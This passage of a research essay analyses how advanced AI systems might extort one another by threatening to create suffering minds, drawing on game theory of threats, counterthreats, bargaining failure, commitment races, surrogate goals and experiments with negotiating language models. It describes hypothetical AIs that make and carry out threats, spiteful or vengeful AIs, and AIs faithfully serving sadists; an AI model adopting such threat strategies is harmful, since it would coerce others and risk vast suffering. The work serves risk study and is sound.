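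Extortion looks just like trade unless we know the default. Once Quarry has made its threat, the two systems are bargaining over what Haven will give Quarry not to carry it out, and any deal leaves both better off than if Quarry did. Suppose Quarry already runs suffering minds because they do its mathematical search with the fewest resources, and it offers to switch to a painless method for ten asteroids. This offer is a trade, but it would be extortion if Quarry would run the minds only to get something for stopping. Haven may be unable to tell which it is. If Haven refuses the trade and the minds go on suffering, the result is an incidental s-risk and does not belong to the conflict pathway.

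The two sides can also disagree about what the default is. In the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans took the default to be a Cuba without nuclear missiles, while the Soviets took it to be that a country may put missiles on an ally's territory, as the United States had done in Turkey. Each could therefore see the other as the aggressor and its own threats as a response. This matters for AIs because an AI that would never extort anyone might still be willing to retaliate. Baumann considers retaliatory threats about as worrying as extortion.

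A threat does not have to involve punishment. *Non-coercive extortion in game theory* (Ramírez, Nagel and colleagues, 2025) describes an extortionist who demands a fee from one player and promises that, if the player refuses, another player will be rewarded for a move that hurts the first. The extortionist has to make the promise binding, because they gain nothing by paying the reward after a refusal. Nobody threatens to attack the victim, but the victim would still have been better off without the extortionist.

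### Alice's button

Baumann works out when extortion is attractive in *Heuristics to assess the feasibility of threats*, using a different Alice and Bob from Forethought's. Each owns $10,000 and values every dollar equally. Alice has a button that would destroy all of Bob's money at a cost to her of $500, and she threatens to press it unless Bob sends her $1,000. Baumann expects extortion to work well only if three conditions hold:

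- Alice's possible gain is larger than her possible loss. She stands to gain $1,000 or lose $500, a ratio of 2.
- Bob loses less by paying than he would save by avoiding execution. Paying costs him $1,000 and saves him the other $9,000, a ratio of about 0.11.
- The threat hurts Bob more than it hurts Alice. It costs him $10,000 and her $500, a ratio of 20.

Changing the numbers can make each condition fail. If the button destroyed $5,000 of Alice's own money, she would be risking five times what she could gain. If she demanded $9,000, paying would be almost as bad for Bob as the threatened loss. If the button destroyed her own savings along with his, Bob would doubt that she would press it.

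The third condition adds nothing in this example, because if Alice's demand exceeds her cost and Bob's total loss is more than twice the demand, the threat must hurt Bob more than twice as much as it hurts Alice. Comparing their losses also requires a common unit, which is money here. For Quarry and Haven, the unit could be asteroids. If the hardware for the threat is worth one asteroid to Quarry, and Haven would give up 20 to prevent the suffering, the ratio is 20 again.

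### How likely is likely enough?

Baumann's conditions leave out what Alice and Bob expect of each other. *The Theory and Practice of Blackmail* (Ellsberg 1968), first given as a lecture in 1959, describes a simple game that includes these expectations. The victim chooses whether to resist or comply, and the threatener chooses whether to accept the answer or punish.

Paying costs Bob $1,000 for certain, assuming that Alice then leaves him alone. If he refuses, he loses $10,000 with probability p, where p is the chance that Alice presses the button. He should therefore pay if

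p × $10,000 > $1,000

or whenever p is above 10%. Ellsberg (1960), in *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices*, calls this kind of threshold a "critical risk". The example there is the probability of an American nuclear strike at which the Soviet Union would be indifferent between waiting and striking first.

The 10% figure assumes that paying has no further consequences. As Baumann points out, giving in can invite more threats, so the total cost may be much higher than the demand. If Bob expects paying now to cost him $5,000 in total, he should refuse unless he thinks the threatener is at least 50% likely to carry out the threat.

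Alice's side is more awkward. Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs her $500 and gets her nothing. Ellsberg regards this as a built-in implausibility of threats, which the threatener has to overcome somehow. If Alice has bound herself to press the button, she gains $1,000 when Bob complies and loses $500 when he refuses. If q is the chance that he complies, the threat pays when

q × $1,000 > (1 − q) × $500

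so she needs q to be above one third.

These thresholds also explain why Baumann's ratios have a cut-off at 1. If the possible gain equals the possible loss, a threatener breaks even when the target is as likely to comply as refuse. A more confident threatener can accept a larger loss relative to the gain. If Alice were 95% sure that Bob would comply, the threat would be worth making even if carrying it out would lose her almost 19 times what she demanded. Baumann calls the conditions heuristics, and they shouldn't be read as strict requirements.

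### Counterthreats

In *Factors of extortion scenarios*, Bob gets a button of his own. It destroys $2,000 of Alice's money and $1,000 of his. If he is certain to press it after Alice presses hers, carrying out her threat now costs her $2,500 and costs him $11,000. (Baumann lets Bob's balance go below zero.)

| | Alice's button only | With Bob's counterthreat |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of execution to Alice | $500 | $2,500 |
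| Loss to Bob | $10,000 | $11,000 |
| Alice's possible gain ÷ possible loss | 2 | 0.4 |
| Harm to Bob ÷ cost to Alice | 20 | 4.4 |
| Bob should pay if execution is likelier than | 10% | 9% |
| Alice should threaten if compliance is likelier than | 33% | 71% |

The counterthreat makes Bob slightly more willing to pay, because his own button would hurt him too. It mainly affects Alice, who now needs to be 71% sure he will pay before a threat is worth making. If she thinks he is only 50% likely to press his button, her expected cost if he refuses is $1,500 and her threshold is 60%.

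Bob's counterthreat has the same weakness as Alice's threat, because pressing his button after his money is gone doesn't bring it back. Baumann suggests people find it easier to commit to retaliation than to extortion. Bob could also punish Alice for making a threat, even if she never carries it out, much as the law does. Baumann thinks the prospect of retaliation, including prosecution, might be one of the main reasons extortion is fairly rare in our society.

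Haven can't deter Quarry by threatening to cause suffering, because Quarry is indifferent to suffering. Haven would have to threaten something Quarry values, such as its hardware, and would need to get past Quarry's defences to carry out the threat. Quarry can carry out its own threat without getting past Haven's defences. Counterthreats therefore probably protect Haven less than they protect Bob, unless Haven has allies or controls something Quarry needs.

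### Threateners choose their targets

A threatener that wants to profit will look for targets that are likely to give in, so the probability of refusal in the next step depends heavily on which targets it chooses in this one.

Suppose Alice could threaten many people like Bob. Half of them are timid and comply 90% of the time, and the other half are stubborn and comply 10% of the time. If she threatened everyone, half would refuse. But she needs at least a one-third chance of compliance to make a threat, so she threatens only the timid half, and 10% of them refuse. So 5% of the whole group receive a threat and refuse it. A forecaster who didn't know about this selection might estimate 25%, by multiplying the 50% of people she threatens by the 50% refusal rate in the whole group.

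Now suppose that pressing the button costs her only $50. Her threshold drops to about 5%, so it's worth threatening the stubborn half as well. She now threatens everyone and 50% refuse, so refused threats are ten times as common as before. A lower cost of execution therefore affects two steps, making threats more frequent and extending them to targets who are less likely to yield.

Ransom policy gives a rough human parallel. Baumann reports that the major Western powers signed a G8 commitment not to pay ransoms to terrorists, but only the United States and the United Kingdom have kept to it. Captors who care mainly about money should then prefer hostages from the other countries. If everyone reliably refused and punished extortion, these captors should give it up.

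Choosing weak targets doesn't guarantee a low refusal rate if the threatener then asks them for more. Sechser's *A Bargaining Theory of Coercion* describes this dilemma for states that coerce others. They want the largest concession they can get without fighting, but larger demands carry a greater risk of war. Suppose Alice has no idea how seriously Bob takes her, and considers every value of p from 0 to 100% equally likely. Bob would refuse a demand for $1,000 only 10% of the time. But her expected profit is highest if she demands $4,750, which he would refuse 47.5% of the time.

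### Why Quarry might do something else

Forethought's *Better Futures* suggests that superintelligent AI could make peaceful trade much easier by making contracts impossible to break and finding far more deals that benefit both sides. Agents that value different things would have the most to gain. For example, a system that wants to build near the sun and one that wants distant galaxies could each give up what it cares little about. But Forethought expects much smaller gains between agents that both want as many resources as possible for incompatible uses. Quarry wants every asteroid it can get, so it has little reason to stop bargaining for more, however many it has.

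Threatening someone can also end future trade with them. If Alice expected to make $600 from later business with Bob, and would lose it by threatening him whether or not he complied, she would need to be more than 73% sure that he would comply. If the business were worth $1,000, the threat wouldn't be profitable even if he were certain to comply. Threats may also make other agents less willing to cooperate, although some might respect or fear a threatener who follows through. This objection looks strong if the two AIs expect to deal with each other for millions of years, but weak if they are dividing up the solar system once and for all.

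A threat to create suffering may anger more agents than a threat to destroy property. Blowing up Haven's factories mainly harms Haven, whereas creating suffering harms everyone who cares about suffering, and they might punish Quarry together. This protection depends on enough of them being willing to take on the burden. Baumann compares measures against extortion to a public good because most agents benefit from them but each would prefer that others take on the burden.

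Some AIs might also refrain from extortion if they think other AIs make decisions much as they do. Quarry, for example, might then take its own choice to extort as evidence that others will extort it. Baumann thinks this could be a strong reason to refrain, at least for an agent that isn't confident it will always be the one making threats.

Even if Quarry doesn't need full proof that the threatened minds can suffer, doubt weakens the threat. If Bob thinks there is a 50% chance that Alice's button is fake, he should pay only if he is at least 20% sure she would press it. If he puts the chance at 95%, he should refuse even if he is certain she would press it. Haven might similarly doubt that Quarry's programs feel anything. Quarry could make up for that doubt by threatening to run more minds, within the limits of its hardware and of Haven's concern.

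### Why suffering might still be the best threat

Forethought argues that Alice can generally exert more pressure, for the same loss to herself, by threatening a specific harm than by threatening to destroy something good or refusing to produce it. If Quarry destroys an asteroid, Haven loses one asteroid, and Quarry has to reach it first. But Quarry could also run suffering minds on one asteroid's worth of hardware, and if Haven cares enough about suffering, preventing that might matter more to it than keeping 20 asteroids.

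Laws can change which threats are attractive. Forethought notes that today people have far fewer legal remedies against someone who threatens to withhold a great benefit than against someone who threatens harm. Without laws against threatening harm, such threats lose one of their main disadvantages. Forethought also thinks powerful groups might not agree on a stable legal system that prevented the worst threats, partly because those threats are hard to define objectively.

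The case for threatening suffering depends mostly on how much less it takes to create suffering than to create anything that would compensate for it, which is unknown. Baumann's ratios all become more favourable to the threatener if suffering takes few resources to create and matters enormously to the target. But if creating it takes as many resources as Haven would give up to prevent it, Quarry would do better to threaten something else or to trade.

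The target may also be able to influence the choice. A surrogate goal is an extra goal that someone gives an AI so that threats will be aimed at something harmless. *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a rival who threatens to spend $100 on adverts attacking Bob's business unless he leaves a market. Bob tells his AI agent to care as much about the rival burning $100 as about the adverts. The rival can now threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting its way, and if the agent refuses and the rival carries out the threat, Bob is not harmed. Haven's designers could likewise have made it care about Quarry wasting computer time. Extortion would be as common as before, but a refused threat could lead to wasted computer time instead of suffering.

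To see whether this could work with language models, Oesterheld and colleagues wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally costly threat to burn money. They tested whether the models gave in to both at the same rate. Simply instructing a model to adopt the surrogate goal worked much less well than two other methods. One was fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the desired behaviour. The other used three separate prompts to detect a threat against the surrogate goal, translate it into the ordinary threat it replaced, and respond to that threat. The three-prompt method also had the fewest side effects on the model's other behaviour.

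These experiments cover only the target's half of the problem. The threatener also has to believe that the target really cares about the surrogate goal. Even then, it has no reason to prefer the harmless threat if both work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the target somewhat less likely to give in to the original threat, but this could backfire if a threatener ignores the surrogate goal and makes the original threat.

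### Spite

Alice has so far cared only about her own money. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* (2023) defines spite as a terminal preference for frustrating other agents' preferences, at least under some conditions. A spiteful agent wants that frustration for its own sake, so it can want to carry out a threat that brings no profit.

Even weak spite could matter if harm is cheap. Suppose Alice values each dollar that Bob loses at 5 cents. Destroying his $10,000 is then worth $500 to her, which is what it costs. If she values his losses any more than that, she would press the button without making a demand. With Bob's counterthreat, she would have to value them at about 23 cents on the dollar. At 3 cents, she still needs some chance of payment before she makes a threat, but without the counterthreat that chance only has to be about 16%, compared with 33%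 if she felt no spite. She would therefore threaten people who are less likely to pay, and more of them would refuse.

Strong spite makes extortion harder. If Alice values Bob's losses at 10 cents on the dollar, she'll want to press the button even after he pays, so he has no reason to pay unless something stops her. An AI like this might still create astronomical suffering, but out of malice rather than through conflict. Vengefulness fits the conflict pathway better. A vengeful agent wants to hurt only those who refuse its demands, so its targets can believe both its threats and its promise to leave them alone if they comply.

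*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* counts vengefulness as a form of spite and gives reasons why training might produce it. Spite can be a strategically useful commitment, because others believe the threats of an agent that would enjoy carrying them out. It could also correlate with high scores in some training environments, such as games that a player wins by harming an opponent. We can't infer from these proposed mechanisms how often training would produce spite.

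*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* acknowledges that removing spite could do harm, because an AI that shares human values might receive worse offers from its rivals if they think it is less spiteful. The Center on Long-Term Risk nevertheless considers reducing spite moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

The spite could also come from humans. *David Althaus's Shortform* warns that sadists may enjoy inflicting suffering for its own sake, and that most fanatical ideologies demonise outsiders. An AI with no spite of its own might serve such people faithfully, and would then threaten suffering even where trade would earn them more.

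## Bargaining failure

Haven would give up as many as 20 asteroids to prevent the suffering, so once Quarry has made its threat, any deal in which Haven hands over fewer than 20 leaves both systems better off than if Quarry carries out the threat. Even dropping the threat for nothing would be better for Quarry than carrying it out, because it would save the one asteroid it would use for the hardware. The fourth step happens only if the two systems reach none of these outcomes, which would be puzzling for systems capable of running a solar system.

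War poses the same puzzle. Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* uses a model that the political scientist James Fearon made standard in 1995. Suppose that Quarry and Haven could fight over 100 asteroids. Each has an even chance of winning them all, and each would lose the equivalent of 10 asteroids by fighting. Fighting is therefore worth 40 asteroids on average to each of them, so both should prefer any peaceful split that gives each between 40 and 60. Goldstein adds that the model doesn't apply when one side is vastly stronger, as humans are compared with ants, because the stronger side then loses almost nothing by fighting.

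### Why rational agents fight

In *When would AGIs engage in conflict?*, part of the Center on Long-Term Risk's 2022 series on AGI conflict, Clifton builds on Fearon to explain how rational agents can end up with an outcome that they all like less than another one. An agent is rational in this sense if it picks the option with the best expected result by its own standards. Clifton names three main causes: private information, an inability to commit to peace, and miscoordination.

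An agent can have private information about its strength or about how much it minds a fight. Suppose Quarry doesn't know whether Haven would give up at most 8 asteroids or at most 20, and thinks both are equally likely. Haven would give up 7 in either case, but would give up 19 only if its limit is 20. If Quarry demands 19, it gains 19 asteroids half the time and loses 1 the other half, for an average gain of 9. That is more than the 7 it could get for certain, so it demands 19. If Haven's limit is 8, it refuses, although both would have preferred Haven handing over 7.

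Haven could announce that its limit is 8, but it would say the same if its limit were 20, so it needs proof. If Haven can prove its limit, it will do so when the limit is 8, and Quarry can then infer from silence that the limit is 20. This process, called unraveling, can reveal all the private information. Unraveling may fail if the proof would also reveal something dangerous, such as a gap in Haven's defences.

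An inability to commit can prevent peace even when nobody has secrets. Suppose Haven's chance of winning a war will fall from 50% to 20% next year. Fighting is worth 40 asteroids to Haven now but will be worth only 10 next year, when Quarry could avoid war by offering just 10. Unless Quarry can bind itself now to a better offer, Haven is better off attacking immediately. Goldstein expects AI to make such shifts in power sharper, because capabilities can jump suddenly.

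A similar problem affects extortion. Haven might give Quarry ten asteroids to be rid of it for good, but refuse if Quarry could demand ten more next year. However, Clifton attributes executed threats to private information or miscoordination, and in the standard examples, an inability to commit leads to an attack. The inability to commit therefore probably adds more to the risk of war between AIs than to the conflict pathway.

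Miscoordination can happen even if the agents have no secrets about their strength or goals and can make binding promises. It happens when several peaceful settlements are possible, each agent tries for the one it likes best, and their attempts clash. Clifton's central example is incompatible commitments, like those of Quarry and Haven.

Some agents might not see conflict as a loss. An unforgiving agent would rather punish its opponent forever than accept anything but its preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, though neither chose to make one. Strictly speaking, this isn't a bargaining failure, since no available agreement would suit both better than conflict. Clifton considers these extreme cases quite unlikely, but milder versions make the other causes of bargaining failure worse. If Quarry enjoyed Haven's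 losses enough to offset its own losses from war, fighting would be worth 50 asteroids to it, and the share it could get in a deal acceptable to both would narrow from 40–60 to 50–60.

### One step with several causes

Clifton also draws a fault tree, a diagram that engineers use to trace a failure back to everything that could have caused it. It has six causes:

- An agent has private information that it can't or won't disclose.
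- The agents can't commit to a cooperative outcome.
- They can't divide the prize and can't draw lots for it.
- They settle into a bad equilibrium although a better one exists. (An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no agent gains by changing its own.)
- They miscoordinate.
- An agent fears that its opponent punishes cooperation.

Clifton argues informally that the list is complete, and considers the bad equilibrium unlikely and the fear of punishment implausible.

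Every step in the conflict pathway must happen, but any one of these causes is enough to make bargaining fail. If each had an independent 10% chance of ruining a negotiation, the chance of failure would be 47%. Completely solving the problems of private information and commitment would only lower it to 34%. Someone who pictures a single cause, such as a threatener who misjudges its target, will probably underestimate the probability of this step.

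Some of the causes lead to conflict only under further conditions, which lowers the estimate. Private information, for example, leads to conflict only if the agent discloses it neither openly nor in exchange for a binding promise about how the other side will use it. If open disclosure fails 40% of the time, and disclosure in exchange for a promise fails in half of those cases, private information blocks a deal 20% of the time.

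### Incompatible commitments

Suppose Quarry and Haven have to divide 100 asteroids. Each makes a binding demand for either 40 or 60 before it knows what the other has demanded. If both demand 60, the result is conflict. Otherwise each gets what it demanded, and if both demand 40, 20 asteroids go unclaimed.

| | Haven demands 40 | Haven demands 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Quarry demands 40 | Quarry 40, Haven 40 | Quarry 40, Haven 60 |
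| Quarry demands 60 | Quarry 60, Haven 40 | Conflict |

Let q be the probability, in Quarry's view, that Haven demands 40. If conflict is worth 0 to Quarry, demanding 60 is better when

60 × q > 40

which means that q is above two thirds. If conflict is worth −60, the condition becomes

60 × q − 60 × (1 − q) > 40

and q has to be above five sixths.

The game has two peaceful equilibria, in which one system demands 60 and the other 40. It also has a mixed equilibrium, in which each chooses at random with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two demands. If each gets 0 from conflict, each demands 60 a third of the time, and they fight 1 time in 9. If each gets −60, each demands 60 a sixth of the time, and they fight 1 time in 36. At −600, they fight 1 time in 1,089. Making conflict worse can therefore make it rarer. Going from −60 to −600 makes each conflict ten times as bad but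 cuts the expected loss from conflict by about two thirds.

This is only partly reassuring about threats of suffering, because the suffering is terrible for Haven but barely hurts Quarry. If Quarry's payoff from conflict is always 0, then in the mixed equilibrium they fight 1 time in 18 when Haven's payoff from conflict is −60, and 1 time in 99 when it is −600. Haven's expected loss now nearly doubles as the threatened suffering gets worse. A crueller threat also gives Quarry no direct reason for caution, since Quarry's threshold stays at two thirds.

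These frequencies depend on each system knowing the other's odds exactly, so they aren't forecasts. Clifton points out that rational agents can be wrong about each other's strategies. If Quarry and Haven are each 90% sure that the other will demand 40, both demand 60 and conflict is certain, even when its payoff is −60.

Waiting to see what the other does would prevent the clash, but the system that waits can get a worse deal. If Haven visibly binds itself to 60 first, Quarry can only choose between 40 and conflict, so it takes 40. Each system therefore has a reason to commit early, and the earlier they commit, the less they know about each other. This is called the commitment races problem.

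Tossing a coin to decide who gets 60 would give each system 50 on average, so a system that already expects to get 60 has no reason to agree. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, describe this obstacle in Chicken, a game in which each player wants the other to swerve and both do terribly if neither swerves. If both players expect to win, no compromise looks better to both of them than playing the game. Each player also has a reason to claim that it expects to win, even if it doesn't.

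Sauerberg and Oesterheld propose binding agreements that make the results better for both players without changing anyone's strategic position. In their version of Chicken, players who collide lose 9 points each. Under the agreement they lose only 2, and the other results improve in proportion or stay the same, so neither player has a reason to play differently and they should collide as often as before.

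Side payments alone can't achieve this in the demand game, because the 60–40 splits already use up all the asteroids, and improving only the outcome of conflict would make both systems more willing to risk it. Sauerberg and Oesterheld show that an outside party can help in almost any game where the players' interests aren't completely opposed. For example, if both get 0 from conflict, Quarry and Haven could agree to give all 100 asteroids to an outsider whenever both demand 60, instead of fighting. They would still get nothing in that case, but an outsider who expected it to happen 1 time in 9 should be willing to pay them up to 11 asteroids in advance.

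Such an agreement reduces the damage done by incompatible demands without changing how likely they are. Of the six probabilities multiplied together in the argument, it would lower the one for execution or the one for astronomical scale.

### Why superintelligent systems might avoid costly conflict

Humans often fight because they can't prove what they want or guarantee what they will do later. AIs may be much better at both. Clifton suggests that they could copy themselves and let their opponents examine the copies to verify which commitments are in place. If full openness would expose a weakness, the copies could inspect each other and report only what the bargain requires. Two AIs could also make a treaty binding by building a successor whose goal is to carry it out.

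Theory supports this optimism up to a point. Clifton cites a 2010 proof about agents that have no private information, can make commitments conditional on each other's, and can randomise together. For such agents, any efficient outcome that gives each more than it could guarantee itself can be an equilibrium. Agents with private information also have an efficient equilibrium if they can disclose that information conditionally. But these results show only that a peaceful equilibrium exists, not that the agents will reach one, and the demand game has two peaceful equilibria.

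Experiments with language models suggest that binding agreements help a lot. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six models play four games in which everyone gains from cooperation but each player is tempted to cheat. Without help, the models got 7% of the gains from full cooperation. They got about 80% when they could sign contracts that moved payments between them, about 70% when they could hand their decisions to a mediator, and 23–32% when they were shown other players' past behaviour. Even with contracts, rejecting the contract and cheating remained an equilibrium.

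The wording of the agreement matters too. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026) used a board game in which players pay coloured chips to move and, on some boards, can finish only with chips from the other player. On those boards, both players finished 61% of the time with promises that either could break, and 79% with contracts that transferred the chips automatically. When a judge model had to interpret an agreement in ordinary language, both finished only 46% of the time. Players promised about as many chips in these agreements as in the automatic contracts, but they relied too heavily on the agreement and made fewer of the additional trades they needed.

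A capable target might also refuse to reward threats at all. If Quarry knows that Haven will always refuse, it can only lose an asteroid by making a threat, so it has no reason to threaten. A softer policy is to accept an unfair demand just rarely enough to make it unprofitable, as in a proposal by Yudkowsky that Clifton mentions. Suppose Haven considers 50 asteroids fair and accepts a demand for 60 only 80% of the time. If Quarry gets nothing from conflict, demanding 60 gets it 48 on average, so it does better to ask for 50.

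Both policies depend on Quarry learning about them before it commits to a demand. Haven's policy of refusal didn't protect it in the original story, because Quarry had assumed Haven would give in. Under the softer policy, they still fight 20% of the time if Quarry has already committed to demanding 60.

### Why they might still fail

The most dangerous period may come before AIs have any of these tools. Clifton notes that an AI may have to choose between building a more transparent successor and keeping up with its rivals. AIs could also become able to start a destructive conflict well before they can inspect an opponent or redesign themselves. Early AGIs might then be little better than humans at proving their intentions and keeping their promises.

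Even mature systems may be limited in what they can verify about each other. A vast civilisation's willingness to fight might depend on so many details that an opponent could discover it only by running resource-intensive simulations. The opponent would also need to check that it was examining the real civilisation.

Current models can read each other's strategies fairly well when the strategies are short programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) gave models the code of 239 strategies for a repeated game and asked them to predict whether each strategy would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right up to 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when meaningless strings replaced every name in the code. Newer models would probably do better. But a short program is far easier to understand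 than another AI, and an opponent could have designed itself to mislead an inspector.

Reading an opponent's code also helps only if a player can rely on its own analysis of that code. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code before playing. Analysing the code was so fragile that the top finishers ignored it.

Clifton argues that even if agents could prove their claims perfectly and make perfectly binding promises, they could still make incompatible commitments, because they sometimes have to commit before they know what others have committed to. Partial progress could make matters worse, because an AI that gets better at binding itself to carry out threats is more likely to be believed, and so may make more of them.

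AIs could add a fallback to their commitments, so that incompatible demands lead to another round of bargaining under different rules. If that round also failed, they could try a third. But this works only if both sides include compatible fallbacks, and an AI that expects its opponent to have one may make a bolder first demand.

The optimistic case therefore seems strong when systems have plenty of time to examine each other before either commits to anything. It is much weaker when two systems become powerful within months of each other, or when civilisations made their commitments long before they met.

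### Bargaining between current AI agents

Today's AI agents usually reach agreement when they can exchange several offers. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models playing a buyer and a seller, in which only the buyer knew how strong demand for the product was. The models reached a deal 98.9% of the time, so private information rarely stopped them from agreeing. However, they took an average of 2.98 rounds, compared with 1.25 for ideal players with the same information. Under the assumed costs of waiting, this delay used up 21–34% of the possible gains. Liang and Xu link the extra rounds to capable models repeatedly making and rejecting offers in search of a better deal.

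Language models also make modest demands. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models on 38 games. In one game, both players name the share they want and get nothing if the two shares add up to more than 100%. When models negotiated with each other, their average demands mostly fell between 32% and 51%, so two typical demands would usually be compatible. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026), most models began by giving way 90% of the time in Chicken. If both players do that independently, both will refuse to give way 1 time in 100. Telling the models that they were similar to their opponents usually made them give way more often.

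Copies of a model can clash if they reason alike but need to act differently. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) told 13 models that they were playing against copies of themselves and gave each one move and no way to communicate. On their scale, 1 is the best joint result, 0 is the worst symmetric equilibrium and −1 is the worst possible result. In games where both players gain by choosing different actions, several smaller models scored below −0.5. The two frontier models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, scored above the equilibrium in nearly every kind of game.

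Knowing more about each other can help or hurt agents, depending on whether they can revise their offers. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) compared how ten models performed with only rough information about each other and with exact knowledge of each other's values and costs. In bargaining with up to six messages, exact information improved the overall results of seven models. Grok 4.7's agreement rate rose from 80% to 100%, but it divided the gains much less evenly.

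The same researchers also ran auctions in which three buyers and three sellers each named one price at the same moment and couldn't change it. Knowing exactly how much there was to win led every model's sellers to ask for more and most models' buyers to offer less. Claude Opus 5.5 achieved 64% of the possible gains, down from 95%, and Grok 4.7 achieved 62%, down from 97%. The auction paired up buyers and sellers who could have achieved over 99% of the gains, but many of them couldn't trade because their prices were too far apart. This resembles incompatible commitments, because the agents demanded more and had no chance to back down.

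More rounds of bargaining don't guarantee a deal either. *Sharing the Road* (2026) describes two negotiations between language models over the use of a road that both began with incompatible demands. In one, the two sides gradually lowered their demands and agreed. In the other, they defended their positions for five rounds and never reached a deal.

Few experiments involve threats. In preliminary tests, Oesterheld and colleagues found that some models seemed inclined never to give in. Even strong models often yielded to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The tests used older models, including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and the researchers had to rewrite the models' instructions to get more varied behaviour.

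These results give some reason to expect agreement between AIs that talk before they commit, but they provide little evidence about how often superintelligent systems would fail to agree. The experimenters set the goals and the rules, and nothing important was at stake. In the negotiations with several offers, the models could not bind themselves to a demand in advance, so those experiments did not test incompatible commitments. Behavior also changes quickly between model generations. In Affonso's games of cooperation, the cooperation rate for OpenAI's small models fell from 50% with GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% with GPT-5 Nano, while the rate for Google's Flash models rose from 8% to 57%.

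## Carrying out the threat

Now that Haven has refused, running the suffering minds would use up one asteroid's worth of Quarry's hardware without getting it any of Haven's asteroids. *Factors of extortion scenarios* treats the target's answer and the threatener's follow-through as separate moves. An estimate should do the same, because threats that are more likely to be carried out tend to be refused less often. A target usually gives in if it expects the threat to be carried out, so more believable threats lead to fewer refusals.

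Suppose Haven correctly judges that Quarry will follow through with probability p, and refuses with probability 1 − p. The chance of a refusal followed by execution is then

p × (1 − p)

which is 9% if p is 10%, 25% if p is 50%, and 9% again if p is 90%. On these assumptions, half-credible threats are the most dangerous. Misjudgement is worse still. If Quarry is certain to follow through and Haven is certain that it is bluffing, execution is certain.

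### Why a threatener would follow through

If Quarry has made an irrevocable commitment, it will carry out the threat however much it loses by doing so. Haven may still refuse if it can't see the commitment. Baumann points out that a commitment may be hard to demonstrate if the threat would be carried out long after the conflict ends. An agent that can't bind itself and considers only the consequences of its next act should drop the threat once the target refuses, unless it wants to punish the target or has a reputation to protect.

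In *Extortion beats brinksmanship, but the audience matters*, AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong gives an example of reputation as a reason to carry out a threat. An extortionist has twenty targets, and one of them resists. The extortionist publishes that target's photos or burns down their shop, which keeps the other nineteen from resisting. The extortionist may even hope that someone will resist, since one punishment could bring full compliance from nineteen people instead of grudging, partial compliance from twenty.

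In the button example, Alice demands $1,000, and pressing the button costs her $500. If she has nineteen other targets, punishing Bob is profitable if it raises each target's chance of paying by more than about 2.6 percentage points. With one other target, it has to raise that chance by more than 50 points. If she has no other targets and no further demands to make of Bob, she can't recover the $500 by punishing him.

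In the original story, Quarry has only one target, so this motive looks weak. Armstrong compares such cases to the Cold War, in which neither superpower had other rivals of similar strength to impress, and thinks the outcome then depends on the particular decision-makers. But carrying out a threat can also influence how the same target responds to later demands. A commenter on Armstrong's post observes that a blackmailer with a set of photos can release one to show that the rest are at risk. Quarry might likewise carry out part of its threat when Haven first refuses, because it plans to make more demands. If it carried out the whole threat, it would have nothing left to threaten.

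An audience can also discourage a threatener from carrying out a threat. Armstrong contrasts extortion with ruining a business deal to get better terms, which gives other potential partners a reason to stay away. Extortion victims can't stay away so easily, but they may be able to retaliate together. Baumann expects the effect on third parties to hurt threateners more often than it helps them, but says this is far from clear.

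### Never giving in

If a target always refuses to give in, a threatener may have no reason to threaten it. This policy is especially useful to a target that faces many threateners. Armstrong's example is a government that won't negotiate with terrorists. Giving in to one group would encourage the others, while the terrorists have no other targets to intimidate by carrying out their threats.

The threatener also has to believe the policy. A public vow helps, because the target would lose credibility by breaking it. But a target that would actually give in has the same reason to make the vow, so a threatener should believe it only as far as it would be hard to fake or damaging for the target to break.

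The policy of never giving in fails against a threatener that has already committed itself. Suppose Alice has to commit before she knows whether Bob ever gives in, and that committing is worthwhile for her only if more than a third of people like him would give in. If 60% would, she commits, and the 40% who never give in are all punished. Refusing doesn't protect Bob, because enough other people would give in to make the threat worthwhile. If only 30% would, she doesn't commit, and even those who would have given in are safe. Never giving in therefore works against a threatener that commits blindly if enough agents do it, but it does little for one agent that does it alone.

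Better prediction doesn't clearly solve this problem. Suppose Quarry and Haven can read each other's code perfectly. Quarry might foresee that Haven would refuse, and so make no threat. But Haven might equally foresee that Quarry has committed itself to carrying out the threat, and so give in. Baumann sees no obvious solution even in this special case.

If only Haven can read its opponent's code, Quarry may have the advantage. Quarry can bind itself to the threat and rely on Haven to notice, and it can't be deterred by a policy it can't read. Haven could respond by ignoring all evidence that the threat is credible and following the policy it would have chosen before it learned anything about Quarry. Quarry might give up on extortion if it predicted this, but if it had already bound itself, it would carry out the threat.

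Another exception arises when the extortionist has an audience of other targets, as Armstrong describes. An extortionist with twenty targets may punish one who is known never to yield, because the punishment is meant to influence the other nineteen.

Threats involving more than two parties can produce refusals for other reasons. Quarry could demand payment from ten systems that all hate suffering. Each would prefer the others to pay, and any that paid would lose its money for nothing if the others refused and Quarry carried out the threat. Baumann suggests this could make extortion less feasible. Several threateners could also target Haven at once. If Haven couldn't meet all their demands in full, some threateners might carry out their threats. Baumann tentatively doubts that such "threat auctions" would work well, since refusing everyone becomes more attractive as the cost of paying rises.

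### How often people carry out threats

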